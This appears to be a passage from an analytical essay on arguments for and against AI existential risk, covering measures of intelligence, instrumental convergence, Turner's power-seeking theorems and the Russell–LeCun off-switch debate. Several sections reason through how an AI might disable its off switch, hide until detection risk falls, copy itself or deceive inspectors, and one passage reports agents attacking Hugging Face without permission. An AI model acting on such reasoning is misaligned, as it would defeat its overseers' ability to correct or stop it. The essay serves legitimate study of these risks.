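Critics often say that nobody can define intelligence, let alone measure it. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a critical essay, notes that the psychologist Edwin Boring had to define it in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests test. The essay adds that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions from experts, no two quite alike.

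In 2007 Legg and Hutter tried to extract what these definitions had in common. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing an action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, such as a maze, a card game or a market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment, so simple environments have a low K. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. Σ sums the weighted rewards over every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's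 intelligence.

The formula counters the objection that a general measure makes no sense. It ranks a mouse, a person and a chess program regardless of what they are made of, and it rewards breadth, since an agent that is good at only one thing earns nearly all its score from a few environments. Hutter had earlier described a theoretical agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score but would need infinite computing power.

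However, nobody can use the formula to test a real system. There are infinitely many environments, and K cannot be computed because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given environment. The formula also leaves out how long an agent takes to think. Worse, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. An environment that takes three bits to describe in one language might take five in another, and this can change which agent ranks as more intelligent.

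The following example has only two environments, X and Y. In one language, X has a K of 3 and Y has a K of 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In the other language, these values are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X is simpler | Score if Y is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.091 | 0.128 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.148 | 0.148 |

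A beats B in one language and loses to it in the other. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can make a very poor agent look excellent, and they therefore called the measure "entirely subjective". Their result weakens the case for one true scale of intelligence. But C does better in both environments, so it wins in both languages and would win under any other weights too. The early argument is about systems like C, and the lack of an agreed scale doesn't settle the empirical question of whether such systems will exist.

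Ben Garfinkel and eight colleagues, including Max Tegmark, made roughly this point as a joke in 2017. "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" pretends to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Alexander uses the parody against Pinker. A cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, even though size can seem too confused an idea to extrapolate. A snake, he writes, is long but only a few inches high, and some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat. Like "bigger," the word "smarter" is clear in extreme cases even if it is vague in close ones.

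The parody is effective against Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but less so against Pinker, who can reply that a cruise ship is bigger than a person in every dimension, while no machine has yet outdone people at every kind of thinking. The parody assumes that AI will one day resemble the ship. Size also has agreed measures, such as volume and weight, that apply to any object, whereas people who measure intelligence must first choose which tests to use.

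*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* raises a narrower problem that the parody doesn't address. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. Both claims assume that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has shown.

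This matters more for premise (1) than for premise (2). Suppose scores on a test double every year. The logarithms of those scores then rise by the same amount every year. Both scales rank the systems and people in the same order, but one shows explosive growth and the other steady progress. We can therefore say that machines have passed people at a task without a scale whose units mean anything, but we need such a scale to say how fast intelligence is growing.

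### The general factor in AI models

Alexander thinks the data have made the philosophical objection obsolete. He says the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills. He cites a 2024 paper by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto as evidence.

Researchers collected the scores of roughly a hundred publicly available language models on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They analysed the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most, then a second combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together for about 97%. Within a family of similar models, scores on these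 components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used in training. The components also predicted how well models would do at more complex work, including tasks for AI agents.

Alexander describes the 80% as the share of variance in a model's scores "on any benchmark". That is too strong, because the figure is for the whole collection of tests, and a single test might fit the pattern much less well.

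Others have found similar patterns but disagree about how many factors there are. David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard in 2023 and reported a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. In the same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which tests researchers choose and how finely they divide abilities, so it's hard to say whether either result is right.

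A strong general factor also doesn't prove that different abilities depend on the same mechanism. If a school tested pupils aged six to sixteen in reading, long division and sprinting, the results would show a large general factor because older children do better at all three. The large differences in size and training among AI models could produce the same effect. Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between a model's size and its general factor, so size accounts for about a quarter of the differences. But better data and training methods could also raise all the scores together.

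In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear in test scores even if no general ability exists. If each test draws on a large random sample of many small, independent abilities, any two tests will overlap and their scores will correlate. This supports Pinker's comparison with horsepower, because a mind made up of separate mechanisms could still produce one dominant factor.

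Alexander also cites animal studies, but this evidence is weaker than he suggests. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland found a general factor when they compared primate species on reports of tool use, innovation and similar behaviour. Alexander credits Evan MacLean and colleagues with extending something similar to birds. They gave 36 species two tests of self-control and found that species with larger brains did better, but two tests of one ability cannot reveal a general factor of intelligence.

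Even if a single general factor explained all the differences between AI models' test scores, it would not show where people belong on that scale. MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of an everyday situation. Ordinary people recruited online scored about 35% on MMLU, while people scored over 95% on HellaSwag. The smallest of Meta's original Llama models, released in 2023, also scored about 35% on MMLU but only 76% on HellaSwag. People's scores do not follow the pattern by which AI models improve, so no point on the models' scale is "the human level".

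Pinker is therefore right about what the factor is, but the correlations matter more to the early argument than their cause. If skills improve together, a company that trains a model to be better at programming and science may unintentionally make it better at deception or computer intrusion too. That would be worrying whether the model contained one mechanism or many.

### Uneven skills and failed forecasts

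Alexander concedes that AI models are currently better than people at many things and worse at others. He expects that as models keep improving, they will eventually pass people even at the tasks they now do worst. That follows only if none of their skills levels off before passing the human level.

Even so, the transition could last for years. Suppose that the best people score 100 at both programming and running a hospital, and that an AI system scores 400 at programming and 10 at running a hospital. If both of the system's scores double every year, it will match the best people at running a hospital after a little over three years, when its programming score will be about 4,000. The system would spend a long period far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, with no single moment at which it passed "the human level".

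This unevenness is only partly reassuring. A system with a serious weakness may be easier to stop, but the dangers in the early argument don't depend on every skill. A machine that could break into any computer would be dangerous even if it were very bad at looking after children. Gaps are also hard for users to see, as Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in 2023 when they gave consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a problem the researchers had designed to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

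Alexander's sharpest criticism concerns Pinker's record of predicting AI progress. In 2022, GPT-3 could not count the trophies on a table after somebody put down two and added one more. Alexander expected larger models to get such questions right, and says Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 answered them easily. In 2023, Pinker noted that that year's models could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though this is OpenAI's own claim.

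Pinker accepts part of this. In his 2022 essay he admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do, and IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* reports that he now says he underestimated how capable language models would become. His errors are evidence that mechanisms he thought necessary were not. They do not refute his general view, since a system can be good at some problems and not others while the list of problems it can solve keeps growing. But because his view is compatible with any amount of progress, it gives little reassurance about what AI systems will be unable to do.

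People on the other side have made bad forecasts too. Around 2001, Yudkowsky's institute expected its own AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel, of the parody paper, cited this forecast in a 2022 critical review of Yudkowsky's record. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, partly because their job involves more than reading scans. Hinton made the mistake Pinker warns about by treating success at one task as success at a whole profession.

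In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker criticizes a more recent forecast, "AI 2027", which Alexander helped to write. This scenario from April 2025 has an ending in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030. Its writers called 2027 the most likely year. Pinker, writing in late November 2026, noted that 2027 was about six weeks away, but acknowledged that their median dates were somewhat later. It is too early to count this forecast as a failure.

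Critics have repeatedly underestimated how far AI models would improve. Alexander reasonably concludes that, although the models will presumably stop improving somewhere, there is no good argument for putting that point at the current level or just below the human one. This doesn't show that the limit is far away, however. The best evidence that the human level is nothing special comes from fields such as chess, where machines went straight past it, but in those fields a machine can play millions of games against itself and learn at once whether it won.

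### When thinking has to wait for an experiment

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's premises in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), available on his site Idle Words. He argued, for example, that Stephen Hawking's vastly greater intelligence would not help him get a cat into a carrier if the cat did not want to go in. The example illustrates the limits of intelligence without physical ability, but Hawking could have asked somebody to pick up the cat. An AI system that can talk to people or pay them could also get their help.

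Kelly had a better argument against "thinkism", his word for the belief that enough thought can solve any problem. He objected that research also needs experiments, many of which take a long time. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Their reasoning was good, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. Then researchers tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo, which meant the treatment had more than doubled the death rate.

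A superintelligence in 1985 might well have been suspicious of these drugs, but it could not have known how many patients they would kill, because nobody had collected the data. Thinking a thousand times faster would not have shortened the ten months. A detailed simulation of the heart might have helped, but building one would have required the results of other experiments.

More intelligence can, however, reduce the number of experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If each drug takes seven years to test and a company tests one at a time, finding one that works will take ten attempts on average, or seventy years. If better reasoning raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to two attempts, or fourteen years. Companies test many drugs at once, so they would save less time, but the saving would still be large. No amount of reasoning can bring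 the time below seven years while the trial takes that long.

Kelly's argument makes some of the more extreme scenarios less plausible, such as a machine that invents an unheard-of technology and uses it within days. A machine that needed a new kind of material or medicine to overpower people would probably have to develop it by trial and error. For a long time it would also need people to run its laboratories, and they might notice what it was doing.

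The need to wait for experiments matters much less where experiments are quick. A program trying to break into a computer learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked, and can make thousands of attempts in a day. OpenAI's agents needed no new science to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. Persuasion is slower, but a system that talks to millions of people can test different approaches on all of them at once. A machine could also wait for its slow experiments to finish, if nobody had a reason to stop it.

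## Why a capable machine could be dangerous without malice

A machine that outdid people at nearly everything would be harmless if it wanted what people want, or if they could always correct it. Premises (3) and (4) are that we cannot count on either. The theory behind them comes mainly from two short papers, one by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro and one by Bostrom. Neither man assumed that machines would hate people, feel anything or want freedom. In this literature, a machine's "goal" is the outcome its choices tend to bring about, such as checkmate for a chess program.

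### Two theses about goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named and defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is hard to deny on that definition, since skill at planning is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor.

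Bostrom allowed small exceptions to his thesis. A very simple machine could not hold a complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent machine that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also tried to keep the thesis independent of disputes about what is rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom answered that the man could still be excellent at planning around it, and that the thesis concerns only that kind of ability.

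The orthogonality thesis is about which machines are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about AI for inferring from it which machines are likely. The criticism is fair, because knowing that a superintelligence could want to count grains of sand doesn't help us estimate the chance that a company will build one that does. Premise (3) depends only on the possibility, but a donor deciding how much to spend needs some idea of the odds.

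Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain part of how a capable machine could be dangerous without malice. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These drives would lead the systems to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge one must resist. Most people fill out a tax return to stay out of trouble, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

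Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that for a wide range of final goals and situations, some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

A machine built to calculate digits of π will calculate more of them if it is still running tomorrow. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even if its designers gave it no wish to survive. Critics who think only evolution can produce a will to live have to answer this argument. The machine also has a reason to protect its goal. It would judge any change to that goal only by how many digits it would go on to calculate, and it would calculate fewer if somebody changed the goal to painting landscapes.

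### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's best-known illustration comes from his 2003 essay "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then ever larger parts of space into paperclip factories. The story resembles his earlier one about the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had also imagined a machine that used up the planet, and everyone on it, to prove a famous mathematical conjecture.

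The example combines the two theses. If orthogonality is true, a brilliant machine can have a trivial goal. If convergence is true, a machine with that goal will try to acquire the metal, land and electricity that people need, and will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Limiting the number of paperclips would not necessarily remove the danger. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine told to make exactly a million could never be completely certain it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check.

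Bostrom's paperclip example shows that a machine could cause a disaster without spite. He chose a silly goal so that nobody could attribute the disaster to spite, and he was not predicting that anyone would build such a machine. The example cannot show how likely such a goal is. Critics also dispute its assumptions that the machine pursues one fixed goal without limit and that it has the power to take over.

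In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now that engineers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. Developers don't write such a system's goal in code, and they may not be sure whether it has a single goal.

### Counting the options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) makes the vague phrase "a wide range of goals" precise enough to prove a theorem.

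Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a hub, from which the agent can go on to any one of three other end states. Each end state pays a fixed reward at every step, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. We don't know the rewards, but we assume they are independent draws from the same distribution and no two are equal. Each of the four end states is then equally likely to be the best, so an agent that knows the rewards will go to the hub three times in four, even though nobody designed it to prefer hubs. If the hub led to 999 end states, the agent would go there 999 times in a thousand.

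The left-hand state can represent being switched off, and the other states everything the agent could do if it kept running. For most reward functions, the agent does better by avoiding being switched off.

The theorem holds without random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways. The left-hand state gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the states behind the hub gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under some technical conditions, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, at least as many rearrangements of any given rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. They measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left-hand state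 scores 1/2 and the hub 3/4.

One example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player who gets caught reaches a single "game over" screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to these outcomes have nothing to do with the game's real score, but under most of them the best strategy is still to avoid the ghosts.

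The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see everything relevant, and perfectly optimal behaviour. The result about long-run outcomes also assumes that the agent values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. If the hub, which the agent only passes through, has its own reward, all rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent gives each step's reward half the weight of the previous step's, it will choose the hub 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. If it looks only one step ahead, it will do so half the time.

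Turner and colleagues listed other limits. Their theorem describes where an agent tends to end up but gives little information about the route, and in one of their environments gaining power is a detour for most rewards. They acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. They also could not say when an agent that seeks power would take it from others, and in the example nobody loses anything when the agent walks to the hub. They still conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, which goes well beyond what they had proved.

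The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. In the model, "off" is a single state, which makes sense for an agent whose goals concern only what it experiences or does. But a machine that runs a hospital might have the goal that its patients recover, and they could recover or die after someone switched it off. "Off" then covers many different futures, and simply counting states no longer favours staying on.

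Turner later argued, in a 2022 essay called "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", that engineers use rewards to adjust a network during training and that, contrary to a common view, the trained network need not aim at reward. If he is right, we can infer little about what a trained network will do from a theorem about which behaviour would earn the most reward. In the same year, he and Prasad Tadepalli proved a similar result for many agents that are not optimal, provided that small changes could redirect them towards a wide range of outcomes. This removes one weakness of the earlier theorem, but it still doesn't establish which outcomes training will favour.

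### How strong the convergence is

Bostrom's thesis combines two claims that are easy to confuse, as the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). One is that some things, such as resources, would be useful for almost any goal. The other is that intelligent machines are therefore likely to pursue them. Nearly anyone would find a billion dollars useful, but it doesn't follow that nearly everyone should try to become a billionaire, since the attempt takes years and usually fails. A machine might likewise benefit from more resources and still have no good reason to pursue them. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving its own mind or hoarding materials would delay the delivery.

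Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, but a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling its off switch would raise that to 90%. But if people had a 30% chance of catching the attempt and would then shut the machine down at once, trying would give it only a 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, chance of success, and it would do better to leave the switch alone. If it got better at hiding and cut the risk of discovery to 10%, trying would raise its chance of success from 72% to 81%.

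Some of Bostrom's defenders suggest that costs fall as intelligence rises, so a superintelligence would pursue things we wouldn't bother with. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. That is true of costs, but a risk of failure is not a desire. The machine in the calculation has the same goal throughout, and it leaves the switch alone until its risk of discovery falls below 20%. Good behaviour from a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same goal would behave.

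Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that, in a single choice between surviving and not surviving, the agent is no more likely to choose survival than not. This is because every set of desires has an equally likely reverse, in which the most wanted future becomes the least wanted, and so on. Reversing the desires makes the better option the worse one, so neither option has an advantage overall.

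This symmetry no longer holds when the agent can choose again later, as it can at the hub, because it will pick whatever it likes best at that point. Gallow therefore finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open. He also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards leaving less to chance, but none towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement as such. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

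Random desires may be a poor guide to real machines, however. Companies build machines to get things done, and most of what they will pay for is easier with more money, more computers and more time. A machine that aims to earn a profit has more use for these than one with random desires. But Gallow also concedes more to Bostrom than necessary. He thinks it reasonable to expect a machine trained for a task to want to do that task rather than something bizarre, but he sets this point aside for the sake of argument.

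Nathaniel Sharadin raises a different objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). Bostrom's argument relies on the idea that some acts promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin considers this account and one other, and argues that neither leads to a dangerous kind of convergence.

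Gallow accepts the preservation of goals, but in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require it. An agent is irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means. An agent that abandons its goal never fails in this way, because it no longer has the goal by the time it neglects it. They may be right about what "rational" means, but a machine that ranked its options by the number of paperclips they led to would still rank deleting its goal near the bottom.

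Bostrom also listed cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for example to win the trust of a partner who can read them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes an extreme case. A stronger machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and reads its code. If the captive adopts the ecosystem goal, the captor will build and maintain a heap of a hundred quadrillion paperclips. If it does not, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip it comes across. The captive therefore adopts the ecosystem goal, because that results in more paperclips.

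### Whether a cleverer machine would have better goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, only a machine with general intelligence, which can step back from its task and consider what else matters, would escape human control. But they say the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which serves a goal that somebody else has set. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who may realise that it is better to lose this battle to win the war. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion doesn't follow because the senses differ.

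Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program far stronger than any that exists. People who fear superintelligence suppose that the program could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

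Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replies that they confuse considering a thought with accepting it. A superintelligence could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would reject the idea because it is intelligent. The Go program could also consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. If utility means games of Go won, the claim is false, and greater intelligence would not lead the program to accept it. The program could also reflect on its goal, but it has no other standard to judge that goal by.

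The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip machine could not broaden its outlook and see that preserving ecosystems is worthier. Häggström answered that the machine's final goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something better, not simply to make paperclips. This answer is consistent but true by definition, and it leaves open whether engineers will ever build machines with final goals in this strict sense. People mostly don't have such goals. They balance several aims, are often unsure what they want, and sometimes change their minds after an argument. Häggström attributes this to human confusion, but machines that learn from human examples might turn out much the same, and could then reason their way into better or worse goals.

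Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, leaves part of the question unsettled. A superintelligence might reform itself if anyone who fully understood those facts would have to act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine could be very good at planning and still lack the ability to understand moral facts. Müller and Cannon say that the idea of a machine having moral insight but no moral motivation is a further assumption that would need its own defence.

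It would be unwise to rely on moral realism for protection, because it would protect us only if moral facts existed, the machine discovered them, the discovery changed its behaviour, and the facts favoured our survival. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, although they do not endorse them. They end by cautioning that they may have gone wrong somewhere, and say that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

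A more popular objection is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also know that nobody wanted it to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in a 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, such as the belief that killing all humans is wrong.

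A capable machine would surely understand our values, but it might not act on them. A tax adviser can know what lawmakers meant by a rule and use that knowledge to find a way around it. If a machine had a goal that conflicted with ours, understanding our intentions better would help it predict when we would try to stop it.

The complaint has some force against the early texts, many of which read as though programmers would write a goal in a few words and the machine would carry out those words literally. Today's AI systems usually understand what a user means by a loosely worded request, so developers can reward them for doing what people meant. This makes a disaster from literal-mindedness less likely, but it does not settle whether training gives a system the goal of doing what people want or only teaches it to act that way while people are checking.

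### Whether people could still intervene

A machine with a reason to resist correction may still be unable to do so. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a common argument for optimism. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. Optimists conclude that people can prevent the disaster by intervening at any of these checkpoints.

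Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning about existential risk himself, mainly from people misusing AI.

Blake Richards and three colleagues argued at more length in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve us because it would need people to supply its electricity and chips, much as we depend on plants for oxygen. But depending on plants hasn't stopped people from clearing a large part of the world's forests to grow the plants they prefer. The superintelligence would also stop needing people once other machines could run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Companies have a commercial reason to automate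 each of these, so society might reach that point without anyone deciding to.

Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after the creation of a superintelligence offer little protection. It could make money on the financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into military networks, and store copies of itself elsewhere before anyone tried to shut it down. Much of this follows from their definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, which include persuasion and hacking. Critics who doubt that intelligence brings power can answer that each of these steps takes more than intelligence. Copies of a very large AI model, for example, need a lot of expensive hardware, and the hardware's owners might notice. But even AI systems that are not superintelligent can sometimes act without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face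 in July 2026, although nobody had given them access to it.

A long list of checkpoints may also give false confidence. Suppose people have an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous machine at each of five checkpoints. If the checkpoints fail independently, the machine will get past all five only about once in 3,000 attempts, but if they always fail together, it will get through one time in five. The failures may not be independent, because a machine that could deceive its inspectors once could probably do it again, and a company that ignored one warning for fear of its competitors might ignore the next for the same reason.

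Swoboda and colleagues see the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all as a more promising checkpoint. For it to work, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, and everyone able to build one would have to refrain. New AI models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers who examine a network's inner workings can arrive at plausible but wrong explanations. As for restraint, Swoboda and colleagues point to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in AI development. No leading laboratory joined it. That is weak evidence about how companies would behave if the danger were obvious. But the danger might not become obvious in time, because a machine waiting until it can safely disable its off switch looks the same, until then, as one that will never touch it.

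## Whether the fear mistakes evolved human drives for intelligence

A machine would need a reason to bide its time. Pinker and others think the early writers took that reason from human nature, and that without it, premise (4) does not follow from premise (3).

### Where the wish for power comes from

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the concept of intelligence. In 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made much the same case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their shared argument runs like this:

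- People want to survive and dominate because these wishes helped their ancestors to reproduce.
- AI systems did not evolve, so nothing has given them such wishes.
- Intelligence supplies the means to a goal but never the goal itself.
- An intelligent machine will therefore not seek power unless somebody builds it to.

Zador and LeCun supported the claim about evolution with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that the pursuit of dominance is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. Pinker likewise attributed despots and serial killers to testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans. He found it telling that few prophets of technology imagine AI developing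 "along female lines".

These comparisons are good evidence that a mind can be intelligent without wanting to dominate others, but they do little to show that such a mind would be safe. Orangutans, for example, are critically endangered largely because people wanted timber and palm oil, not because people wanted to dominate them.

The claim that intelligence never supplies a goal restates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers from it that we have no reason to expect machines to want conquest, while Bostrom infers that we have no reason to expect them to want what is good for us. Since both sides accept the thesis, it cannot settle the dispute. They disagree about what follows from it, and about whether a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal.

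The claim that nothing has given machines such wishes has also weakened since 2019. Today's AI systems did not evolve, but they learned from the writings of humans, who did, and those writings are full of ambition, revenge and the fear of death. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk mentions the suggestion that AI systems may even pick up ideas from the science fiction in their training data. A system could then act as if it wanted to live, although none of its predecessors needed to.

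In 2015 Pinker also thought it bizarre to suppose that engineers would not build safeguards into AI as they went along, using the same common sense that went into food processors, table saws and cars. He wrote that progress in AI was slow and that people would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

The table saw is a poor example. In 2000 an American inventor demonstrated a device that stops the blade when it touches skin. The large manufacturers had commercial reasons not to adopt it and declined to license it, and table saws went on causing thousands of amputations a year in the United States.

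Pinker now concedes something similar about AI. In his 2026 letter to Alexander, he still says that stories like the paperclip one confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, IT之家 reports. But he admits that he did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He takes seriously the dangers of AI agents without proper constraints, bioterrorism and cyberattacks. He recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control, which is close to the recommendations of the 2015 open letter.

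### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange, which is the most direct confrontation between this objection and the theory of instrumental convergence.

Stuart Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person in the room might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time when it leaves the person alone and every time when it presses the button first. It therefore maximizes its reward by pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or an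 instinct for survival.

Zador objected that pressing the button is not the best policy in the real world, where people would retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador answered that 642 and −638 also add up to 4, but hardly anyone asked for two numbers with that sum would pick them. He thought killing people was a similarly valid but unlikely solution, and that people notice it first because they are a violent species.

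Russell was right about his model, which is enough to refute the claim that dangerous behaviour requires a built-in drive. But as Zador argued, we can learn little from it about how often such behaviour would be worthwhile for a real machine. Zador weakened his argument somewhat by suggesting that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. As Russell noted, a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

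LeCun did not dispute the logic, but said it would matter only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligence and stupid enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He compared this to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He is right about the toy problem, where disabling the person raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so any penalty above 0.01 for harming people would stop it.

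But the penalty covers only what somebody thought to include. The same robot might lock the door, or distract the person with a false alarm, if its objective did not count these as harm. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there were too many such exceptions to list, and that there was strong commercial pressure to sell AI before the list was finished. LeCun answered that people must be able to add new terms to the objective whenever a problem appears, much as they correct children by teaching them and companies by passing laws.

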